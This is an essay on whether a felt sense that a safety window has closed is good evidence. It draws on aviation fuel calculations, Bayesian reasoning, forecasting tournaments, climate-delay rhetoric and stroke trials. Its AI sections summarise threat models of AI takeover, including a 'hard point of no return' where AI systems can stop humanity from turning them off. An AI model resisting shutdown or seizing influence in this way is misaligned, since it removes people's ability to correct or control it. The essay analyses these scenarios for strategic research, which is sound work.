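# Whether a sense that a safety window has closed is a reliable guide to action

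## What it means to say that a safety window has closed

A safety window is the period in which given actors, with given means, can still substantially lower a given risk. A surgeon may have one before a tumour spreads, and a government before its rivals acquire a weapon. A closure claim is the claim that a safety window has already closed, which differs from a warning that it is closing, a call to hurry. Doctors, climate scientists and arms-control negotiators have all had to judge closure claims, and in 2026 people working on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) were debating whether their own side had already lost.

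People can mistakenly give up on a window that is still open or keep spending effort on one that has closed. Nobody can tell which mistake is the risk in a particular case without knowing what someone means by saying the window has closed, and the usual wording obscures this. The phrase "point of no return", for example, comes from aviation, where it has an exact and fairly modest meaning.

### The point of no return in aviation

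The phrase "point of no return" came out of aviation in the early 1940s, according to Dictionary.com's entry for it. *Point of No Return (PNR)*, an article in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, defines it as the point in a flight beyond which the aircraft no longer has the fuel to return to the airfield it left and "must proceed to some other destination".

The calculation is short. Let E be the safe endurance in hours: the fuel at take-off, less a reserve, divided by the average hourly burn. Let O be the speed over the ground on the way out and H the speed on the way home. After t hours the aircraft has covered a distance of O × t, and flying that distance back takes O × t / H hours. The crew can turn round until the two legs together use up the endurance:

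t + (O × t) / H = E

t = E × H / (O + H)

An aircraft with 8 hours of endurance that flies at 400 knots outbound into a headwind and 500 knots homeward reaches its point of no return after 8 × 500 / 900, or about 4.4 hours. It is then about 1,780 nautical miles from home.

Choices and circumstances both move this point. With the same aeroplane and wind, a captain who decides to keep one more hour of fuel in reserve cuts E to 7 and reaches the point 33 minutes earlier. If there is a usable runway 600 nautical miles out along the route, the crew need only get back that far, so they can delay the decision until (8 × 500 + 600) / 900 hours, or about 5.1.

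How much a crew loses by passing the point depends on what lies ahead. Barry Schiff, a columnist for the American pilots' association AOPA, argued in *Point of no return* (2021) that passing it has no practical meaning in civil flying, because an airliner that far out is usually much closer to its destination than to its departure point. On a 2,000-mile crossing at the speeds above, the crew would have about 220 miles to go and 1,780 behind them. Schiff thinks pilots should care more about the equal time point, where going on would take as long as going back. He allows one exception, bad weather ahead.

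New Zealand's Transport Accident Investigation Commission described a flight that met this exception in *RNZAF Boeing 757, NZ7571, landing below published minima* (2014). On 7 October 2013 an air force Boeing 757 with 130 people on board left Christchurch for Pegasus Field, an ice runway in Antarctica, without enough fuel to get there and back. The crew had two return points. The more cautious one, which they passed at 12:44, allowed for a loss of cabin pressure, which would have forced them to fly home at low altitude and burn more fuel. The second, which they passed at 13:25, assumed a normal high-altitude return. Forecasters had assured them that a fog bank near the field would stay away, but at 13:45 they received a report of low cloud on the runway. They flew one approach without seeing the ground, circled for nearly two hours, failed to land on a second approach, and landed on the third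 after sighting the lights from about 110 feet. Nobody was hurt, and the aircraft had enough fuel left for one more approach.

Passing the point of safe return had ruled out only Christchurch, though the remaining margin was thin. Other crews had different margins because their aircraft or circumstances differed. The pilots of a Canadian Twin Otter also failed to see the runway at Pegasus Field that afternoon, but their aircraft had skis, so they landed at a snow field 17 kilometres away that the Boeing could not use. The Transport Accident Investigation Commission also describes a 1993 flight in which the crew of a New Zealand Hercules passed their point of safe return before the weather at their destination became unsuitable for landing. They followed an Italian aircraft to a new airstrip they had not known existed.

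Pilots use the point of no return mainly as a deadline. According to SKYbrary's *Alternate Aerodrome*, a crew flying to an isolated airfield must work out the point beforehand and may not pass it unless conditions indicate a safe landing. Crews can calculate it because they know their fuel, speed and distance. People who speak of a point of no return for an epidemic or a technology don't have equivalent measurements.

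### Who, with what means, against which outcome

A claim that a safety window has closed is neither true nor false until it specifies who can no longer act, by what means, and to prevent which outcome. Speakers usually leave these details out. On that October afternoon, "it is too late to land anywhere else" was true of the Boeing's crew but not of the Twin Otter's.

Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) applied the idea to AI in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, with career plans in mind. Ten years of preparation are of little use to someone who by then can no longer change anything, and Kokotajlo argued that people could reach that point well before any AI holds political power. He proposed planning around the date when people working to reduce the risk "lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk".

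Kokotajlo sketched three ways of reaching that date:

- A developer keeps a superhuman system confined and nobody knows how to align it, that is, to make it pursue the aims its makers intend. Rivals are about to build and release their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger.
- Weaker systems spread through the economy, and the money they earn creates too much political opposition to slowing down.
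- AI tools for persuasion damage public reasoning so badly that no one can get governments or developers to take the risk seriously.

He added that influence might be lost gradually over several years, and that the loss might already have begun. In a later edit he separated points of no return caused by AI from those that a nuclear war or a pandemic might cause, which in effect specifies the third term.

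In the discussion below *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, one commenter accepted the practical advice but objected to the concept of a point of no return. The commenter gave the example of a falling one-kilogram ball. When it becomes too late to stop the ball from hitting the ground depends on the strength of the net. After t seconds the ball has a momentum of 9.8 × t, so a net that can hold a momentum of X will catch it until X / 9.8 seconds have passed, and a net twice as strong doubles the time. A planner therefore can't find the point of no return first and then use it to decide how strong a net to buy. The commenter concluded that such points are part of a planner's model of the world, not of the world itself.

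Kokotajlo agreed, and noted that he had defined the point relative to a "we". The commenter replied that influence over AI has been lost gradually, some of it when OpenAI launched and some when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything for the problem in 1960. A pessimist should therefore think that most of the loss has already happened. Kokotajlo answered that he measures the loss from whatever influence the group has now, so the point lies ahead by definition.

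The commenter is right about the logic, but this barely weakens Kokotajlo's advice. A navigator's point is also relative to a particular aircraft and set of airfields, and crews still find it useful. The dispute over the baseline matters more. Say a group could have lowered some risk by 40 percentage points ten years ago and can lower it by 4 today. Its window has almost closed if we measure from ten years ago, but if we measure from today, it is open and will stay open until most of the 4 points have gone. Someone asking what went wrong needs the earlier baseline, while someone deciding what to do next year only needs to know about the 4 points and what it would take to achieve them.

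The means have to be ones that the actors know of or could find in time. Otherwise no window ever closes, because, as another participant in the thread observed, in the extreme people always "could" sit down and type out the code of a friendly superintelligence. The airstrip of 1993 is a borderline case. It was there all along, but it helped the Hercules crew only because they had an Italian aircraft to follow.

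### Four claims that people run together

Someone who says "it is too late" may be making any of four claims:

- The harm is now certain.
- The best outcome is out of reach, but better and worse ones remain.
- One tool no longer works.
- One group has lost its influence.

If the harm is certain, no tool or group can prevent it. But the loss of one tool, or of one group's ability to prevent the harm, doesn't make the harm certain. The Boeing's crew could no longer return to Christchurch and still landed. In Kokotajlo's story about persuasion, a particular community can no longer get people to listen to a particular message. Whether a general, a trade union or an insurance company could still get attention is a separate question. His story about the confined superhuman system comes much closer to certain harm, and he calls that situation "game over".

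The claim that only the best outcome has gone is perhaps the easiest to misread, and another aviation case shows how harmful the misreading can be. *Point of No Return* (Rosenkrans, 2011) describes computer simulations by Nihad Daidzic, a professor of aviation at Minnesota State University, of jets that have already touched down. Below a certain speed, the remaining runway is too short for the pilot to take off again. By then the pilot may also be unable to stop on the runway, in which case neither a normal landing nor a safe takeoff is possible. Daidzic advises pilots in that position to stay on the ground and accept running off the end, because trying to lift off will be catastrophic. US investigators similarly concluded that accepting an overrun would most likely have prevented an accident at Owatonna, Minnesota, in July 2008, or made it less severe. The captain of a business jet had tried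 to take off again late in the landing roll.

The captain at Owatonna acted as if a window were open after it had closed. A pilot who stopped braking because an overrun had become unavoidable would make the opposite mistake, and would run off the runway at a higher speed than necessary. Both pilots would have overlooked that some of the outcomes still possible were much worse than others.

### Hard and soft points of no return

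A safety window can close because people are no longer able to act or because they are no longer willing to. Gabriel Alfour, who writes on the politics of AI, distinguishes the two cases in *AI Timelines and Points of no return* (2025). He defines the hard point of no return as the moment when AI systems are powerful and intelligent enough to prevent humanity from turning them off. At the soft point, people could still turn the systems off but will not want to, because economies, armies or romantic attachments have become too entangled with them. Alfour expects the soft point to come first and thinks it is roughly as irrecoverable as the hard one.

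In a longer essay he defined the soft point slightly differently, as the stage at which too little "geopolitical will" remains to turn the systems off. A commenter objected that governments with no wish to stop AI today may acquire one later, which makes it odd to speak of a point of no return. The commenter's scenarios included a Chinese leader who decides that superintelligence must be stopped and forces negotiations under threat of war, and voters who bring opponents of AI to power after the job market collapses. The commenter admitted that none of these scenarios was attractive or sure to work.

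Alfour conceded that he had put the point badly. He had meant a condition in which governments and institutions are so captive that "there's not really any independent will to govern left". This meaning fits the words "no return", but it makes the claim much harder to establish. Anyone can observe that governments lack the will to act this year, but showing that the will cannot come back would require showing that no electorate, court or army remains that could form it. Past political reversals have been sudden enough to warrant caution about drawing that conclusion.

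Another participant would say the window closes when even the most powerful people can no longer discover that a system is misaligned, or can no longer act on the discovery. By this definition, a society could be willing and able to intervene and still miss its window because nobody could tell that the system was misaligned.

### Why late control costs more

David Collingridge described the general form of this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is young, but they cannot yet foresee its effects. By the time it is in wide use and they can see the effects, change has become "expensive, difficult, and time-consuming". The dilemma gives some support to each side of any argument about whether a window has closed, because those who want control lack the evidence to persuade anyone early on and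 face entrenched opposition once they have it.

Economists call this entrenchment lock-in. Each user of a technology gives others a reason to adapt to it. Suppliers build factories for it, workers learn its skills, and lawmakers write rules around it, and all of them would lose something if it changed. Cities on the west coast of the United States, for example, grew up around the car in a way that older eastern cities did not, and a planner who now wants fewer cars has to deal with the streets as well as the vehicles. The historian Thomas Hughes used the term "technological momentum" for the way large systems become harder to steer as they mature.

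Collingridge, however, called such change "expensive", which means it is still possible. Suppose that bringing a technology under control would cost 1 billion dollars today, that the cost doubles every two years, and that control would prevent 100 billion dollars' worth of harm whenever it came. A group that can raise 10 billion dollars can afford this for a little under seven years. For society as a whole, control is worth the cost for about thirteen years. Between those two points, the window has closed for that group but is still open for a richer coalition. After thirteen years, control is still possible, but it would cost more than the harm it would prevent.

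The figures are invented, and in practice the benefit would also shrink as harm accumulated, which would bring the later date forward. The Boeing over the Southern Ocean was different because no sum of money could have put more fuel in its tanks. Most claims that a window has closed on a technology are about costs, and costs fall on particular people. In the eighth year of the example, a government could still afford to control the technology, but the small group could not. A member of the group who announces that nobody can control it any more is therefore mistaken, and so is a colleague who carries on alone with the original plan as if the group's own window were still open.

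## Where the sense of being too late comes from, and how much it proves

People who can't calculate whether a window has closed, as a pilot can with fuel, often rely on a sense that it is too late to act. That sense is evidence of uncertain quality. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, can be used to calculate how likely it is that the window has closed when someone has this sense. The calculation requires three numbers: how often comparable windows turn out to be closed (the base rate), how often people have the sense when a window has closed, and how often they have it when the window is still open.

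### What one signal is worth

Suppose that 20% of comparable windows are closed, and that people feel it is too late in 90% of the closed cases and 40% of the open ones. Out of 100 windows, 20 are closed, and people have the sense about 18 of them. The other 80 are open, and people have the sense about 32 of those. They therefore feel too late 50 times and are right 18 times, or 36%:

P(closed | sense) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.36

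The feeling has nearly doubled the probability that the window is closed, but the window is still more likely to be open. Open windows are four times as common as closed ones, and they also set off the feeling fairly often. Someone who overlooked this might have put the probability of closure at 90%, because the feeling accompanies nine in ten closed windows.

These numbers are invented, because nobody has counted how often people give up on a safety window that later turns out to be open. Changing each number shows how much it affects the result.

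| Comparable windows that are closed | Sense arises if closed | Sense arises if open | Probability of closure, given the sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 40% | 36% |
| 20% | 100% | 40% | 38% |
| 20% | 90% | 10% | 69% |
| 20% | 90% | 2.5% | 90% |
| 20% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 5% | 90% | 40% | 11% |
| 50% | 90% | 40% | 69% |

Noticing every closed window instead of 90% of them makes a person's sense of being too late only two percentage points more likely to be correct. Cutting false alarms from 40% to 10% makes it 33 points more likely. The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the rate of correct alarms divided by the rate of false ones, or 0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25 in the first row. Multiplying the odds by this ratio turns 1 to 4 into 2.25 to 4. At a base rate of 20%, the ratio has to reach 4 before closure is as likely as not, and 36 before it is 90% likely. People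 who feel that it is too late about everything have a ratio of 1, so their feeling doesn't change the odds.

Feeling that there is still time is evidence too. In the first example, people feel this way in 50 cases, and the window is closed in only 2 of them, or 4%. But the figure is this low only because the example assumes that people nearly always notice closure. A more cheerful group might feel too late about only 30% of closed windows and 10% of open ones. When they feel there is still time, the probability of closure falls only from 20% to 16%, and they would keep working at 14 of the 20 closed windows.

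### Measurements, failed plans and lost influence

The likelihood ratio depends heavily on what caused the feeling. It is highest when the cause is a measured change in something that determines whether the means of reaching safety still work. For example, if a crew feels it is too late to get home because its gauges show too little fuel, the feeling is very unlikely to be a false alarm.

Measurements of related things are weaker evidence that a safety window has closed. A rising score on a benchmark, a standard test of an AI system's abilities, shows that the technology is advancing and perhaps that there is less time than people thought, but it doesn't show whether governments can still restrict the technology. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) notes that on 12 June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models from the developer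 Anthropic, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anyone who had concluded from benchmark scores alone that governments could no longer act would have been wrong.

The failure of one's own plan is weaker evidence that the window has closed than it feels, because most plans fail even when the window is open. Suppose a plan to reduce some risk is certain to fail if the window has closed and has a 70% chance of failing if it is open. Its failure then has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4, and raises the probability of closure from 20% to 26%. If three unrelated plans fail, the probability rises to 42%. The failure of three versions of the same plan is little more evidence than the failure of one, since they probably all failed for the same reason.

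When the sense of being too late comes from lost influence, it may be accurate about the person who has it. An adviser whose minister has just lost office may have no way left to influence policy. But the adviser's experience is weak evidence about anyone else's window, because ministers lose office for many reasons unrelated to the risk. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would first restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance that one of them would do so by 2030. A campaigner with no remaining contacts in any of those governments could correctly conclude that the campaign was over and still have no reason to lower that estimate by much.

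### Low mood and accurate judgment

Low mood can make people feel that it is too late even when nothing has changed. This would matter less if sad people saw the world more clearly, and a well-known line of research suggested that they do.

In 1979 the psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson had students choose on each trial whether to press a button, then asked how much control they had had over a light. The light came on regardless of what they did. Mildly depressed students were better at detecting this, while the others overestimated their control. The idea that depressed people judge their control more accurately became known as "depressive realism", and other researchers have cited the experiment more than 2,000 times.

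*Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* attributes the result to passivity, saying that depressed people press the button less often and so get better information. If the light comes on in three-quarters of 40 trials, whatever anyone does, a student who presses 36 times sees the light follow a press 27 times and has only 4 other trials to compare with. A student who presses 20 times sees 15 lights after pressing and 15 without, and can easily tell that the button does nothing. On this account, the second student ran a better experiment by accident and need not have had better judgment. Pressing less helps only up to a point, because someone who never presses can't tell a dead button from a working one. A person who gave up on a risk years ago is in roughly the same position.

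In *Sadder ≠ Wiser* (2022), Dev, Moore and colleagues retested the theory with 246 online workers and 134 students, having registered their plan in advance. Each participant had 40 rounds with a button and a light. According to *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*, the university press office's article on Neuroscience News, the button did nothing for two groups, and the light came on in either a quarter or three-quarters of their rounds. A third group had some control. The researchers also asked people to estimate their own scores on an intelligence test, to check for overconfidence.

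Dev and colleagues found no evidence that people with more depressive symptoms judged their control more accurately or were less overconfident. Among the online workers, those with more symptoms if anything overestimated their control, though the researchers suspected that this was due to anxiety rather than depression.

One failed replication would not settle the matter, but the largest body of evidence now also leans slightly against the theory, though some earlier pooled analyses had found a slight effect in its favour. In *Depression and accuracy of judgment*, Yeung, Lam and Chan combined 151 samples with 33,043 people and found that depressed people judged less accurately by 0.09 standard deviations. If accuracy follows a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen depressed person would be less accurate than a randomly chosen person without depression between 52 and 53 times in 100.

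In *Depressive symptoms are associated with unrealistic negative predictions of future life events*, Strunk, Lopez and DeRubeis (2006) asked 153 participants to estimate the chances of 40 events in their own lives over the next 30 days, and later to report which had happened. People with more depressive symptoms made unrealistically negative predictions. This task is somewhat closer than the experiments with buttons and lights to judging whether there is time to prevent a disaster, though still different from it. Another study, covered by PsyPost in *Depression is linked to a genuine pessimistic bias*, also had people predict everyday events and revise their expectations afterwards. People with depression became more hopeful after good news, but the change was fragile and easily reversed. If the same happens with larger risks, a low-spirited researcher who hears of a promising treaty or treatment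 may return to the old estimate within weeks without learning anything that undermines the news.

Being discouraged about the climate or AI is not the same as being depressed, so these results apply only loosely here. They do remove a reason for giving gloomy people's judgments extra weight. But a listener shouldn't discount a judgment merely because the person who made it is unhappy. If a glaciologist is miserable because of what the measurements show, the measurements still deserve their full weight, but the misery isn't additional evidence.

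### The forecasting record of pessimists

Some people are pessimistic from conviction, whatever their mood, and forecasting tournaments can be used to check their record. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people made forecasts about threats to humanity over short and long periods. Some were specialists in a relevant field, and the others were "superforecasters", generalists who had done unusually well on earlier short-range questions.

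*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. The participants discussed their reasons for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much.

By 2025 the organisers knew the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) found that neither side had been more accurate so far. People's accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with how dangerous they thought the long run would be. Specialists forecasting in their own field and superforecasters scored about equally well. Individuals in both groups did much better than members of the public, but failed to beat a rule that predicted no change or one that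 extended the current trend.

The two groups tied overall, but both underestimated AI progress and overestimated climate technology. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Specialists had given this outcome a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%. Superforecasters had expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and specialists had expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

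A pessimist could fairly point out that both surprises made matters worse, since faster AI leaves less time to prepare and slower carbon capture leaves fewer ways to act. The specialists, who worried more about AI, also forecast AI progress more accurately. But the record doesn't support a general rule of trusting the gloomier group or the better-informed one. For the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the specialists' median forecast was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, while the actual price was $7.50.

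Karger and colleagues also noticed that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. One explanation is that people look harder for confirming evidence when they don't risk being proved wrong soon. That would be a serious problem for claims that a safety window has closed, which rarely come with a date by which they can be checked. But the pattern could also arise without this bias, because someone who believes that AI will be harmless until it passes a certain level of ability and very dangerous afterwards should make mild forecasts for next year and alarming ones for 2100. The 38 resolved questions can't distinguish between these explanations, and they are too few to discredit anyone's view of the century.

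Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey of 421 people about AI in 2025 and describes them as mostly junior. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to outdo human workers at every task would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction. This pessimistic group forecast test scores well. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, their median forecast was 40% and the best score by the end of the year was 40.7%.

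The forecasters did worse on the effects of AI outside the laboratory. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (the current rate of income, scaled up to a full year) to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advance as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Those who expected all-round superior machines by 2030, and so thought the least time was left, scored about the same on the benchmark questions as those who expected them later.

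A claim that the window for AI safety has closed is mostly about what companies will earn, what voters will care about and what governments will do. On this evidence, well-informed pessimists can predict the technology's progress a year ahead and still misjudge the politics by a factor of two or three.

Forecasting tournaments also usually measure how large a risk is rather than whether anyone can still lower it. The window can be open even when the risk is 90%, if one law would halve it, and closed when the risk is 10%, if nobody can reduce it. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey came closer to measuring whether the risk can be lowered, because it covered the chance of catastrophe under different rates of AI progress. The median expert puts the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 10% if AI advances rapidly up to 2030, and at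 2% if progress is slow. These experts evidently think that the pace makes a large difference, though the numbers alone can't show whether anyone is still able to change it.

### Counting one signal many times

People who feel that it is too late often find that their colleagues feel the same, and take this as confirmation. Whether it is depends on where the colleagues got the feeling. Return to the first example, with a base rate of 20% and a likelihood ratio of 2.25. If five colleagues reach the sense independently, each one multiplies the odds by 2.25:

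(1 / 4) × 2.25⁵ ≈ 14.4

Odds of 14.4 to 1 are a probability of 94%. If all five people took their view from the same alarming briefing, and would have believed whatever it contained, they provide only one signal, and the probability is 36%, as it was for one person. If their views come from two independent briefings, it is 56%. An outside observer could not tell these three offices apart, because each has five worried people.

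Most real groups fall somewhere in between. Statisticians have a formula for a related case, the averaging of n equally reliable estimates whose errors all have the same correlation r with one another. The average is as good as that of this many independent estimates:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.5, ten colleagues count as 1.8 independent ones and a hundred count as 1.98. The number never reaches 2, however many more join. Therefore, one outsider who has looked at different evidence can add more than the next ninety insiders.

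Other people's opinions can still be informative. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the 2022 tournament, the median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. Their errors differed enough to partly cancel out, as one would hope from a group that included people with opposing views.

The 421 people in Epoch AI's survey were recruited from less varied sources. The AI Digest, which ran the survey, found most of them through its posts on X and its newsletter, so many of them probably read the same things. Their agreement about the danger is some evidence, but much weaker evidence than 421 independent opinions would be.

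People may also see agreement where there is none. Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated the other participants' long-range forecasts of that risk. Anyone who does this counts the same evidence several times and also counts support that doesn't exist.

### Speakers who gain from the claim

The sense of being too late sometimes comes from listening to people who would lose money or power if others acted. In *Discourses of climate delay*, Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues (2020) collected twelve arguments that accept that the climate is changing but justify doing little about it. They grouped the arguments by whether the speaker denies that action is our responsibility, that large changes are necessary, that the benefits justify the costs, or that success is still possible. They call the last group "surrender" and describe two versions of it.

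In the "change is impossible" version, the speaker holds that politics or human nature will defeat any strong policy. For example, a New York Times opinion writer called ending carbon emissions within five or ten years "scarcely imaginable, much less feasible". In "doomism", the speaker holds that catastrophe is already certain. A New Yorker writer argued that to prepare for a climate apocalypse "we need to admit that we can't prevent it". On this view, people can only adapt or, in religious versions, trust in God.

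The New York Times writer may well have been right about five or ten years. Even when a target is out of reach, slower cuts can still prevent a great deal of harm. The argument causes delay only when a listener confuses losing the best outcome with losing everything.

It is less clear who benefits from spreading the idea that it is too late. Lamb and colleagues worry about interest groups that fight regulation, and they quote the oil company BP and a petroleum lobbyist as examples of other arguments for delay. But both of their quotations for surrender come from opinion writers. They acknowledge that arguments for delay often contain partial truths, that people may offer them in good faith, and that they can't tell from their study who uses them or how often. They therefore give good reason to think that arguments for surrender would suit fossil-fuel producers, but much less reason to think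 that most people hear them from producers.

The commercial interest is easier to see in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026), which analyzes six US Senate hearings on AI, held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of proceedings. One recurring theme Leach found in the testimony was that AI is inevitable. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker NVIDIA, told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", because the algorithms are public and anyone can send software around the world at the press of a button. Senator Cory Booker used the same image at another hearing.

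Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was less direct. He contrasted giving society time to adjust to the technology with building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once. Leach objects that there are other choices, since both of these assume the company will build the system. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush without law enforcement. Two of the subcommittee's witnesses, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed an open letter calling for such a pause.

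These statements differ in strength. Dally was right that nobody can unpublish an algorithm. But Leach cites researchers who point out that nearly every AI start-up depends on the computing infrastructure of Microsoft, Amazon or Google, and a government can identify those three companies. Blumenthal was predicting what politicians would do. As chair of a Senate subcommittee, he knew more about that than most people and had some influence over it. Leach also finds a contradiction in the industry's case. Its representatives present AI as unstoppable, but also as so fragile that anything beyond light regulation might stall it. A company that really believed nothing could slow the technology would have little reason to lobby against attempts to slow it.

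Leach's evidence is one researcher's reading of the transcripts, illustrated with chosen examples, with no count of how often each witness treated AI as inevitable. It also doesn't show that the senators got the idea from the industry. Leach writes that the participants overwhelmingly represented technology companies, but the appendix lists only eight of the 21 under the technology industry alone, and several more as having ties to it or having left it.

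People with quite different interests talk about AI's future in similar ways. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare a text by a group that fears human extinction from AI, a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen in favour of faster progress, and a statement from a research institute concerned with AI's present harms. They argue that all three camps tend to treat the technology's future as settled in advance. One text from each camp is a small sample, and they also report that the institute does not regard AI as inevitable. Still, the comparison is a reason not to assume a commercial motive behind every claim that nothing can stop AI.

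A defender of Dally or of the oil company would be right to reply that a speaker's interest doesn't make a claim false. It does make the claim weaker evidence, as Bayes' rule shows. Suppose the company would announce that it is too late in 95% of cases where the window has closed and in 90% of cases where it is open. Its announcement then raises the probability of closure only from 20% to 21%. That is almost no evidence of closure, but it isn't evidence that the window is open either. Any data or argument the company supplies deserves the same checking as anyone else's. If the company instead admits that there is still time, which it would do in 5% of closed cases and 10% of open ones, the probability falls from 20% to 11%. The admission is stronger evidence than the announcement because the company had a reason not to make it.

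The same discount applies to people who gain from saying that a window is open. A charity that raises money to prevent a disaster, or a laboratory that wants more funding for a remedy, has a reason to say that there is still time, and would probably say so whether or not it was true. If it told its funders that the window had closed and that they should give elsewhere, they would have good reason to take the claim seriously.

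## How to find out whether a window has really closed

Other people's feelings and interests are only indirect evidence about whether a safety window has closed. Examining what the remedy depends on is more direct. One way is to measure the time since the trouble began and compare it with a limit. The other is to check whether there is still something left to save. Measuring time is quick and easy, and it works well when every case worsens at the same speed. When speeds differ, people who rely on it sometimes give up while the window is still open and sometimes act after it has closed.

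Suppose two stroke patients each have 100 millilitres of brain tissue at risk, and one loses 20 millilitres an hour while the other loses 2. A doctor who treats everyone within six hours and nobody later will treat the fast patient at five and a half hours, when none of that tissue is left. The same doctor will turn away the slow patient at seven hours, when 86 millilitres are still alive.

Stroke doctors have tested the time limits for treatment in randomised trials. Climate scientists have used computer models to test a common claim about unavoidable warming, and they still disagree about whether they can detect an approaching tipping point early enough to act.

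### Stroke: from hours to living tissue

In an ischaemic stroke, a clot blocks an artery that supplies the brain. The worst affected tissue, called the core, dies first. The tissue around it, called the penumbra, gets too little blood to work but stays alive for a while, partly because neighbouring vessels supply some blood. Doctors can dissolve the clot with a drug (thrombolysis) or pull it out through a catheter (thrombectomy). Either treatment can save penumbra but can't revive dead tissue. The drug makes bleeding in the brain more likely.

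*Acute Ischemic Stroke in 2026* (Solarte Ordoñez, Zambrano Urbano and colleagues, 2026) reviews the trials that set the time limit for the drug alteplase. In the NINDS trial of 1995, patients who received it within 3 hours were about 30% more likely to recover without disability, although 6.4% had a symptomatic brain haemorrhage, against 0.6% of the others. In 2008 the ECASS III trial extended the limit to 4.5 hours. Three months later, 52.4% of its treated patients had little or no disability, compared with 45.2% on placebo. New evidence alone therefore meant that a patient who arrived after four hours, too late for the drug in 2007, was in time for it in 2009.

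The usual time limit for thrombectomy was 6 hours. *Reperfusion therapy in acute ischemic stroke*, a review from early 2018, still called the evidence beyond that point insufficient, because no randomised trial had made treatment after 6 hours a condition of enrolment. Two trials that did were just then reporting their results: DAWN, in a report led by Nogueira and Jovin (2017), and DEFUSE 3, in one led by Albers (2018). Both teams used scans to choose patients who still seemed to have tissue worth saving, then randomly assigned them to thrombectomy with standard care or to standard care alone.

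| | DAWN | DEFUSE 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours since the patient was last known to be well | 6 to 24 | 6 to 16 |
| Patients (thrombectomy / standard care) | 107 / 99 | 92 / 90 |
| Centres | 26, in North America, Europe and Australia | 38, in the United States |
| Sign of tissue worth saving | Symptoms too severe for the small volume of dead tissue | Region short of blood at least 1.8 times the volume of the core |
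| Functionally independent after 90 days | 49% / 13% | 45% / 17% |
| Dead after 90 days | 19% / 18% | 14% / 26% |

The DAWN researchers reasoned that if a patient is badly disabled but little tissue has died, living tissue must be causing many of the symptoms. For example, a patient under 80 could qualify with a score of 10 on a 42-point severity scale and a core of dead tissue smaller than 31 millilitres. The DEFUSE 3 researchers measured the threatened region directly. Albers describes a 59-year-old man who woke with a stroke 13 hours after he was last known to be well. His core was 23 millilitres, and the whole region short of blood was 128. He was far too late under the six-hour rule, but about four-fifths of the region still looked salvageable.

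Both teams stopped their trials early because the benefit was so clear. The company that makes the clot-removal device paid for DAWN, and company staff analysed the data, which would be a reason for caution if DAWN were the only trial. But the US National Institutes of Health paid for DEFUSE 3, and the results were similar.

The trials support choosing patients by scan more firmly than they support any particular time limit. In DAWN, 114 of the 206 patients woke up with their symptoms, and the researchers measured the delay from before they went to bed. Some of these strokes may have begun shortly before morning, so the true delay may have been much shorter than the recorded one. Nogueira and Jovin found no sign that the benefit depended on how the stroke had begun, but only 25 of their patients had a stroke that someone witnessed.

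Any one patient still loses brain tissue while waiting. *Thrombectomy Outcomes for Anterior Circulation Stroke in the 6–24 h Time Window* cites pooled trial data in which the chance of independence fell with each hour of delay. Yet the treated patients in DAWN did about as well as patients in five earlier trials, who had mostly received thrombectomy within six hours and 46% of whom became independent. Albers found a similar pattern in DEFUSE 3, called it paradoxical, and suggested that the scans had selected people with good alternative blood supply and slowly growing damage. People whose damage grew quickly had already lost their tissue and never entered the trial.

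Many late patients still could not be helped. Nogueira and Jovin cite earlier studies suggesting that only about a third of people who arrive between 6 and 24 hours after this kind of stroke would qualify for treatment on a scan like theirs. Of the patients who did qualify and received thrombectomy, about half were not independent three months later.

Some of the patients who were ruled out by a scan were also treatable. Prabhakaran, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) review six newer trials in patients with large cores in the American Heart Association's current guideline, *2026 Guideline for the Early Management of Patients With Acute Ischemic Stroke*. In these trials, 19.5% of patients became independent after thrombectomy, compared with 7.5% without it. Prabhakaran and colleagues explain that the scans had been showing tissue that was likely to die, some of which was still alive. Doctors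 who used scans instead of time limits were still giving up on some patients too early, because they took a prediction that tissue would die as a measurement of tissue already dead.

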